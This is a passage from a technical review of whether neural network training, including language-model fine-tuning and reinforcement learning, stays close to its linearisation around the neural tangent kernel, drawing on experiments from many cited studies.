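The linearisation can mispredict how well a network will perform and still correctly predict which tasks will be harder for it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested this in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* using a quantity called alignment. For a task with labels f(x) equal to 1 or −1, the alignment is the average of f(x)K(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs, where K is the network's initial kernel. In the two-point example, the labels (1, 1) have an alignment of 1.5 and the labels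 (1, −1) have an alignment of 0.5, so the theory predicts that the first task is easier.

One set of experiments used CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with the sign of one of the initial kernel's eigenfunctions. Validation accuracy fell as the eigenvalue fell, both for real networks and for their linearisations. The real networks also took longer to fit eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues and moved their parameters further. The order of difficulty was the same for both, but the linearisations were far more accurate on these tasks than the real networks.

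In another set of tasks, the label depended on which side of a plane the input lay. Convolutional networks again did better on the tasks with higher alignment, but this time they were much more accurate than their linearisations, even though Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had used the kernel to choose the planes. So the initial kernel can help predict which of two tasks is harder, but not how accurate the network will be on either one, or whether linearising the network will raise or lower that accuracy.

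### Kernels taken after some training

A network can also be linearised after some training, instead of at its random starting point. Fort and colleagues trained a residual network for a while, linearised it at the parameters it had reached, and then trained only the linearisation. They repeated this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, switching to the linearisation at many different points in training. A full run lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training data.

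Switching from training the full network to training its linearisation after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at initialisation. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the way through training, gave about the same error as training the full network to the end. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then at a slower, steady rate.

To test whether large learning rates were responsible, Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network after the switch, at the lowest learning rate that converged within 1,000 epochs. When they switched in the first few epochs, the full network ended with a lower error than the linearisation. When they switched later, the two had similar errors. A small learning rate is therefore not enough to make a network of ordinary width behave linearly from the start.

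Part of the improvement may arise because the later linearisation starts from a partly trained function. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by using only the kernel and discarding the function the network had learned. They trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, took each network's kernel at the end of training and used it to fit 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images gave lower errors, so the kernel itself had improved. But when they fixed the number of images used to train the kernel, its error fell more slowly with new data than the network's did.

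The two studies disagree about when the kernel improves. Vyas and colleagues found steady improvement throughout most of training and disputed earlier reports that the kernel nearly settles after a few epochs. The training settings may explain the difference, since Vyas and colleagues stayed below the threshold learning rate, while Fort and colleagues used ordinary schedules. Either way, the kernel keeps changing long after the first few epochs.

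These results are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the later part of training is close to a linear problem. They do not prove that the initial tangent space lacks a good classifier. It may contain one that linearised training misses, because gradient descent picks the smallest parameter change that fits the data. But the hypothesis was supposed to make the solution computable from the starting network and the data. The useful kernel exists only after some nonlinear training, so computing the solution this way requires running that part of training first. Fort and colleagues also found a match only in error rates, and did not show that the linearisation and the full network learn the same function.

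Changes to the kernel during training do not always improve the result. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the kernel shifts mostly along a single direction, which helps the network fit its training labels quickly. On some tasks, including the one with eigenfunction labels, this led to overfitting, and the fixed initial kernel gave better predictions on new images.

### Transformers and language models

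None of these experiments used a transformer. In their 2020 comparison, Lee and colleagues listed self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text, among the components still to be studied. Comparable measurements of transformers trained from scratch are still rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026, especially for language-model pretraining. One reason is probably the amount of computation required. Computing the exact pooling kernel for CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU-hours, though training the linearisation of a small transformer directly would take far less.

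Recent theory has largely moved on from the lazy regime. Huang and Deng's (2026) review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describes a shift towards explaining how internal representations change during training. The shift shows what theorists now think is worth explaining, but it is not evidence of how far any language model moves from its linearisation. The CompleteP results suggest that departing from the linearisation is useful for transformers, but they do not show how large the departure is in a typical run.

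The results on images give some reason to expect that larger language models will not stay closer to their linearisations. If developers keep the ratio of width to depth fixed and increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, doubling the width also doubles the depth and multiplies both the parameters and the data by about eight. The data therefore grows much faster than the width, and in the image experiments more data pushed networks away from their linearisations.

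## The objection that a linearised network cannot learn features

Trained image classifiers usually outperformed their linearisations, and their kernels improved as training went on. A leading explanation is feature learning. A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge, an eye or the tense of a verb, that part of a network comes to represent because it helps with the task. A common objection to the tangent space hypothesis is that a linearised network cannot learn features at all:

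1. In the lazy limit, training changes the activity of each hidden unit by an amount that shrinks to zero as the width grows.
2. The output still changes by a finite amount, because the many small changes add up.
3. The hidden representations therefore stay as they were at random initialisation.
4. Real networks do learn features, and engineers rely on this when they adapt a trained network to a new task.
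5. So real networks are not in the lazy limit.

This objection is to premise 3, that realistic networks stay near their linearisation. It doesn't affect the theorems about very wide networks. A linearised network can still recognise dogs if its tangent space contains a dog detector, because its output can become that detector. But no hidden unit does, so the network has no internal dog detector to reuse elsewhere. Researchers disagree about what counts as feature learning, but according to the 2026 overview by Simon and colleagues, they all agree that it at least requires the hidden activities on a given input to change.

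### Hidden units that hardly move

The factor 1/√n in front of the output also scales down the training signal that reaches each hidden unit, so each unit's activity changes by only order 1/√n. To see what this does to the layer as a whole, Yang and Hu use a feature kernel, which compares the hidden activities on two inputs:

F(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′)

Here hⱼ(x) is the activity of unit j on input x. If every hⱼ changes by order 1/√n, each term in the sum changes by at most that order, and so does the average. At infinite width, F therefore keeps its initial value for every pair of inputs. Suppose we then replace the last layer with a new one trained on the hidden activities with squared-error loss. The result depends on the inputs only through F, so the trained network is no better for this purpose than an untrained one.

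In the product network, the activity of unit j on the input 1 is its weight wⱼ, and F(1, 1) starts at 1. Training to the target of 1 raises F(1, 1) to 1.005 at width 100 and 1.00005 at width 10,000. With the factor 1/n, which gives a feature-learning limit, F(1, 1) rises to 1.41 at every width.

Radford Neal saw the problem in the 1990s, when he proved that very wide random networks with one hidden layer behave like Gaussian processes, which are Gaussian distributions over functions. He called the limit disappointing because "infinite networks do not have hidden units that represent 'hidden features'". Pleiss and Cunningham quote the remark in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) and prove a version of it for Bayesian learning. They show that the average prediction at finite width is a mixture over many kernels, with the data determining how much each contributes, but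 that at infinite width the mixture collapses to a single kernel that does not depend on the data.

Pleiss and Cunningham fitted a noisy step function with a two-layer model in which each unit can be any smooth random function. With one unit per layer, the model fitted the step well, because the first layer could stretch the input near the jump. At infinite width, the model applied the same degree of smoothness everywhere and fitted worse. Ordinary networks trained with a penalty on squared weights also got worse beyond a certain width, about 500 units on CIFAR-10 and 16 or fewer on small data sets. Pleiss and Cunningham warn that this trend may not hold without the penalty.

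### Whether combinations of units can change

In 2021, interstice, a pseudonymous contributor to the same online discussions, raised the objection and debated it with Wentworth. Interstice argued that a lazily trained network could contain a car detector only if random initialisation had already produced one, which was extremely unlikely for anything so complex.

Wentworth first asked why whatever changes the output would not also change the hidden units. The answer was the 1/√n scaling of the training signal. Wentworth replied that this covered only one step of gradient descent, but the question was what happens by the end of training. After interstice pointed to the proof in the original NTK paper, which covers many steps, Wentworth accepted that individual units do not change.

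Wentworth still doubted that this ruled out features. Researchers who study the insides of networks often find meaningful features in weighted sums of units rather than in single units. They sometimes look for these sums with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activities vary most. In reply, interstice argued that sums did not help, because adding up n units also adds up their initial activities, which typically come to order √n, much larger than a change of order 1. Wentworth pointed out that this estimate assumes a random combination. At that, interstice conceded that if each unit's weight in the sum is the output's derivative with respect to that unit, the sum changes about as much as the output, but maintained that almost all other combinations stay fixed.

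Both hold in the product network. The combination (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, with each aⱼ held at its initial value, starts at 0 and ends at about 0.5 at any width. If random signs replace the aⱼ, the typical change is 0.05 at width 100 and 0.005 at width 10,000.

Principal component analysis would probably not find the combination of hidden activities that changes during training. The vector of hidden activities on the input 1 has length √n, and training moves it by a distance of only about 0.5. In a wide network, the directions of greatest variation are therefore almost entirely those of the random initial features. The combination that changes is also closely tied to the output for the particular task, so it is a poor candidate for a reusable feature.

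### Transfer to a new task

The second disagreement was about transfer, in which training on one task helps with another. Wentworth objected to interstice's original claim that lazily trained networks cannot do this at all, arguing that a fixed kernel does not rule it out. Training on the new task starts from the function learned on the old one, which may be a better starting point. Since many solutions fit the new data, the starting point also affects which one training reaches.

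The formula for the linearised solution shows how much can carry over. Let g be the function learned on the old task, X the new training inputs, y their labels and w the kernel weights for a test input x. After training on the new task, the output is

f(x) = g(x) + w·(y − g(X))

In the two-point example, both weights are 0.5 and the labels are 1 and 0. Suppose the right answer on the test input is 1. Starting from an output of zero, the linearisation predicts 0.5. If the old task was the same and g already gives the right answer on all three inputs, the linearisation predicts 1, so the earlier training has helped.

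Reversing the sign of the new task makes the labels −1 and 0 and the right answer −1. A fresh start gives −0.5, but starting from g gives 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, which is further from the right answer. A network with a hidden unit that had learned the relevant property could handle either version by changing the sign of one weight in its last layer.

This was essentially the position interstice took after conceding that the original claim had been careless. A lazily trained network does the least transfer possible. For learning to transfer between two tasks that involve eyes, the eyes must be related to the output in the same way in both. Yang and Hu's theorem covers a different case, in which a new last layer replaces the old one. The old function is then lost, and in the kernel limit pretraining gives no benefit, even if training on the new task adjusts every layer.

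Wentworth still had doubts because he thought experiments showed that kernels capture everything important about how networks perform on their original task. On that view, if kernels cannot also explain transfer, then transfer must have nothing to do with what makes networks good at that task. He thought it more likely that people were misinterpreting the theorem. According to interstice, kernels and networks agreed closely only on easy tasks, and a test on ImageNet would be more informative. The accuracy gaps and learning curves measured on images have since weakened Wentworth's premise, although poorly trained linearisations account for some of the gaps.

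### Word embeddings

Yang and Hu tested the objection on Word2Vec, an early method for learning from large amounts of text. It gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for words with similar uses. In their version, a network with one hidden layer receives the average of the words around a gap and learns to predict the missing word. A word's embedding is the list of hidden activities the network produces when given that word alone.

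The test consists of analogies. To find the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman", one takes the embedding of "man", subtracts that of "woman" and adds that of "queen". The answer is the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result, and it should be "king". Yang and Hu trained on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 71,291 words, and on a larger sample with 142,276 words. The networks of finite width used μP, so they could learn features. The percentages of correct answers were:

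| Hidden layer | Smaller text | Larger text |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| Width 1,024 | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Infinite width, feature-learning limit | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Infinite width, kernel limit | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the theory, because the embeddings stay random in the kernel limit and the method therefore picks an answer at random from the whole vocabulary. Training would slightly move the embeddings of a finite network with the 1/√n factor, but the comparison doesn't show how well that network would do.

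In a second experiment, the last layer carried over from one task to the next, so the kernel limit could transfer something. Each task was to tell apart five handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. After training on many such tasks, a network with eight hidden units got 64.5% right, compared with 41.7% for the kernel limit and 20% for guessing.

### An attempt to recover features in the lazy limit

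St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that features do change in the kernel limit when one looks at the whole hidden layer instead of single units. Their main theoretical result concerns the inner product Σⱼ hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′) in the last hidden layer, which they argue changes during training even as the width goes to infinity.

This is compatible with Yang and Hu's result, because St-Arnaud and colleagues do not divide by the width. In the product network at width n, the inner product for the input 1 rises from n to about n + 0.5, so the relative change shrinks as 1/n. Transfer depends on the relative change, because the overall scale of a kernel does not affect the regression solution. A new last layer would still learn almost exactly what it would have learned from the untrained units.

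They also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of the Wikipedia text. Its last hidden layer moved a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. The largest change in any single unit was 0.096 in the narrower network and 0.138 in the wider one. In the lazy limit, the distance should level off and the changes in single units should shrink, so these two networks do not show the limiting behaviour. The measurements also cover only how far the layer moved, which does not establish that it became more useful.

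One criticism of the Word2Vec experiment is that its network was unusually simple. It had an identity activation function and one-hot inputs, which give each word its own position, so the embeddings of different words started out uncorrelated. A second hidden layer and ReLU units would make them correlated from the start. In a very wide network, however, the correlation would be the same for every pair of different words, because one-hot vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The initial correlations would therefore contain no information about which words have similar meanings.

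### Being able to represent a function and learning it from few examples

A very wide linearised network can approximate essentially any function of a fixed number of inputs, given enough data. As interstice stressed, this is a weak property. A table with one entry for every possible input can also represent any function, but filling it in takes an example of every input. It is more useful to ask how many examples a method needs when the target has a simple structure that is not built into the method.

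Theorists have proved that networks need far fewer examples than kernels to learn several kinds of target. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) lists such results for polynomials that depend on only a few directions in the input, the parity of a small subset of bits, and staircase functions. The source of the difference is clearest for staircase functions.

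Let the input be d bits z₁, …, z_d, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Each term adds one bit to those already in use. The learner has no prior information about which three of the d bits matter.

Consider the kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network. It treats all the bits alike, so all d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 products of three bits have the same eigenvalue and the same learnability. Because the learnabilities add up to at most the number of examples m, regression can recover at most this fraction of the last term:

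6m / (d(d − 1)(d − 2))

Recovering half of the target takes at least 2,030 examples when the input has 30 bits, and at least 83 million when it has 1,000. A different kernel could do better on this target by favouring the three bits it depends on, but someone would have to choose that kernel before seeing the labels.

A network that learns features can find the relevant bits one at a time:

1. The label is correlated with z₁ and with no other single bit, so gradient descent increases the hidden units' weights on z₁.
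2. The slopes of the hidden units' activation functions then depend on z₁. This gives the weights on z₂ a consistent push, because multiplying the term z₁z₂ by z₁ leaves z₂.
3. Once the units respond to both bits, the same mechanism brings in z₃.

The first step requires measuring d correlations. With m examples, each correlation has a random error of about 1/√m, and the vector of errors has a length of about √(d/m). This is small compared with the signal once m is well above d. The network therefore needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, whereas the kernel needs a number proportional to d³. The theorem by Abbe and co-workers that Göring and colleagues cite gives a bound proportional to d, but its constant grows extremely fast with the degree of the target, so the proof guarantees an advantage only for very long inputs.

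In experiments the advantage appears much sooner. Göring and colleagues used 30-bit inputs and a staircase function with eight terms, the largest of which is a product of seven bits. With 20,000 examples, a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units reached a test loss of 0.0000002. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven bits from 30, so a kernel that treats the bits alike could have recovered at most 1% of the largest term from the same examples. Its expected squared error from that term alone would be at least 0.98.

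The network's advantage depends on the target's staircase structure. If the target is z₁z₂z₃ alone, no single bit is correlated with the label, so gradient descent has no easy first step. Abbe and co-workers showed that this structure is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few bits efficiently with SGD.

Theorems of this kind show that networks outperform kernels on some tasks, but not how common those tasks are. On CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues found that a residual network and its kernel had similar test errors up to about 10,000 training images. On the staircase function, the network already did far better than the kernel after about 1,000 examples. The initial kernel suits photographs much better than it suits a product of seven unknown bits.

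### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but start to do well on new data only much later. Researchers call this grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain it as a change of regime. The network first fits the data with its initial features, much as kernel regression would, and only later learns features that generalise. They expect this under three conditions:

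- The labels do not line up with the initial kernel's leading eigenvectors.
- There are enough training examples for the network to generalise eventually, but not so many that test loss falls together with training loss.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

A network with six weights is enough to show the effect. Let

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + u₃v₃x₃

and suppose the rule to learn is that the output equals x₂. The training inputs are (1, 1, 0), with label 1, and (1, 0, 1), with label 0. The test input is (1.5, 0, 0), so the right answer is 0. Each u starts at 10 and each v at 0. With such large initial weights, training is lazy at first, and it reaches the smallest parameter change that fits the labels. The products uᵢvᵢ are then (1/3, 2/3, −1/3), as in the earlier three-parameter example, and the test output is 0.5.

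Now add weight decay at a rate of 0.001 times each weight's size. Under gradient flow, the test output develops as follows:

| Training time | Test output (right answer 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 2,300 | 0.45 |
| 3,450 | 0.21 |
| 4,600 | 0.07 |
| 5,760 | 0.02 |

From time 0.1 onwards, both training outputs stay within about 0.001 of their labels, so the later change is almost invisible in the training loss. The change happens because weight decay slowly removes the initial imbalance between the u and v weights. Once they are similar in size, a product p requires squared weights that add up to about 2|p|, so weight decay favours the solution whose products have the smallest total absolute value. This is (0, 1, 0), with a total of 1, whereas the lazy solution has a total of 4/3. The kernel also changes, from weighting the three coordinates equally to giving x₂ about 60 times as much weight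 as the others.

If the u weights start at 0.1 instead of 10, there is no long delay. The network fits both labels to within 0.01 after about 20 units of time, and by then the test output has fallen to 0.08.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in larger systems. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on simple linear models of training, they showed in various settings that methods for escaping the lazy regime also remove the delay. These include reducing the initial weights or output scale and increasing the size of the targets. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the regime themselves. Their tests included handwritten digits and one-layer transformers, which are far smaller than current language models.

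*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the same two phases mathematically, a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning one. It also cites evidence that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that changes in the overall size of the weights often accompany grokking, but that it remains unclear whether they cause it.

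Where this account is right, the kernel formula can predict the function a network computes when it first fits its data, yet fail to predict the function it computes at the end of training.

### More feature learning is not always better

A network that moves further from its linearisation does not necessarily generalise better. Göring and colleagues tested this relationship by separating the strength of feature learning, which is how much the internal representations change, from its quality. They measured quality by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its kernel, given the same number of examples.

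If the strength of feature learning indicated its quality, networks trained on true labels should score differently from networks trained on shuffled labels, which leave nothing general to learn. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish the two cases. On the staircase function, it distinguished them once there were about 3,000 examples, but the difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, which had little effect on test error. Another measure, based on how few features of the last hidden layer account for the output, did not distinguish true from shuffled labels on either task.

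This fits the finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and co-workers that changes in the kernel can lead to overfitting. A network can also generalise well with almost no change in its features if the initial kernel already suits the task. A large change in the kernel is therefore not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything useful. These results do not support the claim that realistic networks are lazy, because the networks in question did change.

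After Göring and colleagues modified one of the measures, it did track test error closely on the staircase function. The modified measure captures how few last-layer features are needed to account for the true target, rather than for the network's own output. Computing it requires knowing the target function, so it cannot predict how well a network will generalise when that function is unknown.

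## Fine-tuning a pretrained model as a linearised problem

For fine-tuning, the tangent space hypothesis says that training stays close to the linearisation around the pretrained parameters rather than around random ones. This tangent space contains the features that pretraining built, so the objection that a linearised network cannot learn features is much weaker. The claim is also narrower, because it does not explain pretraining itself.

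The toy network f(x) = θx + θ²x² shows the difference. Suppose pretraining has moved θ from 1 to 3. Fine-tuning then starts from the function 3x + 9x², which is not in the tangent space at θ = 1. This function outputs 12 at x = 1, and the fine-tuning target there is 12.7. Fitting the target moves θ to 3.099, and the network then outputs 6.503 at x = −1. When trained on the same target, the linearisation at θ = 3 gives 6.5 at x = −1, while the linearisation at θ = 1 gives 3.57.

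Chizat and co-workers' condition for lazy training gives a general reason to expect fine-tuning to stay close to the linearised model. The condition requires a quantity κ to be small, and κ is proportional to the initial error |f₀ − y|. If a pretrained model is nearly right to begin with, κ may therefore be small even at ordinary width. But pretraining also changes the first and second derivatives in the formula for κ, so a small initial error doesn't guarantee a small κ.

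### Prompts and the kernel

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this argument in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed that if the pretrained model's error on the new task goes to zero as the width grows, fine-tuning becomes lazy, which they call kernel behaviour, under some conditions on how the network scales with width.

Whether the initial error is small depends on how one poses the task. Malladi and colleagues used a model trained to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, they added "It was ___." to the end and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible", which made the task a special case of what the model already does. The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer to the model. If that layer starts with random weights, the initial error does not vanish, however good the pretrained model is.

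They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. One test fitted the examples with the tangent kernel of the pretrained model. Another took the parameter change that ordinary fine-tuning had produced and inserted it into the linearisation. The second test, known as post-hoc linearisation, checks the approximation but predicts nothing in advance, because it needs the result of training. With 64 examples per class, it gave these accuracies:

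| Task | Pretrained | Post-hoc linearisation | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (the same, for captions) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

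Malladi and colleagues report that the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, and that eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. Their thresholds were lenient, since the linearisation only had to recover half of the gain from fine-tuning, and a kernel whose entries had all doubled would still have counted as fixed.

The gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was much smaller with a prompt than with a new output layer. On a task of detecting duplicate questions, the kernel scored 2.8 points lower than fine-tuning when a prompt was used, and 16.4 points lower when a new output layer was used.

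Fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behaviour on five tasks: QNLI, MNLI, SNLI, sorting questions by type, and judging whether short phrases are positive. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. For question types, the prompt was just a colon, and the kernel reached 77.8% compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning. For MNLI and SNLI, inserting "Maybe" between the two sentences made them ungrammatical. These explanations came after the results and do not account for all of them. The pretrained model did better than guessing on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, but was close to guessing on RTE, another test of implication, where the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning.

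More data also widened the gap on some tasks. In rating films on a five-point scale, the kernel matched fine-tuning with 64 examples per class but was 3.7 points behind with 512. The experiments covered only one model and small data sets, and the theory for Adam covers only the early part of training.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Post-hoc linearisation gave a clearer negative result for image models. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on eight image classification tasks. At all three model sizes tested, applying the parameter change from fine-tuning to the linearised model gave much lower accuracy than the fine-tuned model, so ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP was not lazy.

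Task arithmetic edits a pretrained model by adding or subtracting task vectors. A task vector is the parameter change from fine-tuning on one task. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained parameters often gives a model that can do all the tasks, and subtracting one makes the model worse at that task. Researchers have suggested that this works because fine-tuning is nearly linear. In a linearisation, the effects of two parameter changes add up. They don't in the toy network, where moving θ from 1 to 2 raises the output at x = 1 by 4, but moving it twice as far raises the output by 10 rather than 8.

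Linearity alone is not enough for task arithmetic, because adding the vector for satellite photographs could still change the output on pictures of cars. Each vector must also have little effect on inputs from other tasks, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. A nonlinear network can have this property too.

They then trained the linearisation itself on each task. Its accuracy on single tasks was usually close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and its task vectors combined better. For the CLIP model they call ViT-B/32, the average accuracies were:

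| Method | All eight vectors added | Target task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, unchanged | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Training the linearisation | 76.5% | 10.9% |

A lower figure in the second column means the subtraction removed more of the model's ability to do the task. After every subtraction, the model kept about 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task.

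The tangent space at the pretrained model therefore contained good solutions, although ordinary training did not stay near it. Pretraining was essential. When the same architecture started from random weights, its linearisation reached 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, compared with 48.5% for the full network, and adding the task vectors gave accuracies no better than chance.

### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning near the start

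Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, changed the training objective so that the parameters stay near their pretrained values. They added the penalty

(ρ/2) |θ − θ₀|²

where θ₀ is the pretrained parameters and ρ sets the penalty's strength. They apply it selectively, switching it off whenever pulling the parameters back would increase the training loss. The training error therefore never rises under gradient flow.

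As before, let |r(0)| be the length of the initial error vector and G a bound on the matrix of training gradients. For squared-error loss and a constant penalty, the distance moved by time t satisfies

|θ(t) − θ₀| ≤ 2G |r(0)| (1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ

The loss pushes the parameters away from θ₀ at a speed of at most 2G|r(0)|, while the penalty pulls them back at a speed of ρ times their distance from θ₀. That distance can therefore never exceed 2G|r(0)|/ρ. Without the penalty, the limit on the distance grows in proportion to the time t.

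Let M be an upper bound on how much the gradient matrix changes per unit of distance. The gap between the network's training outputs and those of the linearised model is then at most

2G² |r(0)| (1 + 4M|r(0)|/ρ) (t − (1 − e^(−ρt))/ρ)

This bound keeps growing with training time, even if M = 0 and the network is exactly linear in its parameters, because the proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearisation trained without it. Neither model's training error ever exceeds |r(0)|, so their outputs can never differ by more than 2|r(0)|. The bound exceeds this limit by time 1/G² + 1/ρ at the latest, after which it gives no further information.

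The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds to some weight matrices a trainable correction, which is the product of two narrow matrices. Malladi and colleagues had shown that this leaves the tangent kernel almost unchanged if the narrow matrices are wide enough, so if full fine-tuning by SGD shows kernel behaviour, LoRA should as well. On film reviews from SST-2, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured:

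| Penalty strength ρ | Distance moved | Gap from linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 cut the distance by 87% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it cut the gap by only 17%, and a weak penalty made the gap larger. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the same penalty of 10 cut the distance by 64% and the gap by 24%.

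The penalty creates the regime that the theory describes. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis applies only to penalised fine-tuning, although the paper's title suggests an explanation of ordinary fine-tuning. They think ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes also tend to stay near the pretrained weights, but leave this to future work. The CLIP results show that this tendency can't be assumed.

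They also asked whether the kernel's eigenvalues before training could predict performance after it. From 32 training examples, they computed a condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest with a small constant added to both. For every choice of trainable weights, CoLA had the highest condition number and the lowest accuracy of four data sets, and SST-2 had the second-highest condition number and the second-lowest accuracy. The condition number can therefore indicate which tasks are harder in much less time than fine-tuning takes. For the largest data set, computing the kernel took 245 seconds and fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

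The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to train. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on which weights were trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The theory doesn't explain the pattern across tasks either. The theorem uses the largest eigenvalue to set a lower bound on the training error and the smallest to set an upper bound. In practice the smallest eigenvalue was almost zero, so the upper bound was close to the error from predicting zero everywhere. A larger top eigenvalue reduces the lower bound, but in the experiments it tended to accompany higher loss.

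### How learning one response changes others

A kernel can help explain fine-tuning even if it changes during training. In a 2025 conference paper, Ren and Sutherland used it to follow one step at a time. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their equation, a step of size η on input x changes the log-probabilities of the responses to another input x′ by approximately

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

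Here G(x) is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output scores on x. The current tangent kernel K carries the change over to x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Because K is recalculated at every step, the equation does not assume lazy training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that, for predictions over many steps, Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker condition than a constant kernel and found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable.

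The equation can explain a side effect of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and one training step lowers the probability of the third. Gradient descent lowers that response's score and raises the other scores in proportion to the responses' probabilities. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, the new probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. The second response has become less likely although the step did not target it, and the most likely response has gained the probability that the other two lost. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect in models that handle images and text to rejected responses that were already unlikely.

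### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems and receives a reward when a program confirms that an answer is correct. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied post-hoc linearisation to reasoning models trained this way. The linearisation around the pretrained model often approximated the trained model well, and the internal features had changed little. This is the most direct recent evidence for the fine-tuning version of the hypothesis.

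A post-hoc linearisation does not make the outcome computable in advance. The kernel formula also assumes fixed training examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. Even if the model's output scores were exactly linear in its parameters, each training step would change which answers it generates next, so one would still have to simulate the training to predict the result.

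Nguyen and colleagues connect lazy training to what these models fail to learn. Training on a mixture of problems mostly improved the model on those it could already solve fairly well. To study this under controlled conditions, they pretrained small networks on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the worse the initial kernel matched the labels of the rare digits, and the longer the network took to learn them. Training mainly on rare digits initially raised the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, but this chance fell with prolonged training as the network forgot the common digits. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that long training on hard problems can take a model out of the lazy regime.

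Less direct evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's parameters even when it is free to change them all. This is compatible with lazy training but does not establish it, since a small parameter change can still alter the kernel. The squeezing effect also appears in reinforcement learning, and *SPS* (2026) argues that it concentrates probability on already dominant tokens, the pieces of text a model generates, and so limits the search for new solutions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that Ren's framework needs more detail to describe such training, because the strength of each update varies from token to token and the training responses change at every iteration.

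In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a related assumption to choose worked solutions for a model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. They measured how fast the loss would initially fall and assumed that this rate would not drop below a fixed fraction of its starting value. The solutions they selected made the loss fall faster, and models trained on them outperformed those trained on other selections. These results support the assumption about speed, which is much weaker than assuming a constant kernel.

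### Which predictions the evidence supports

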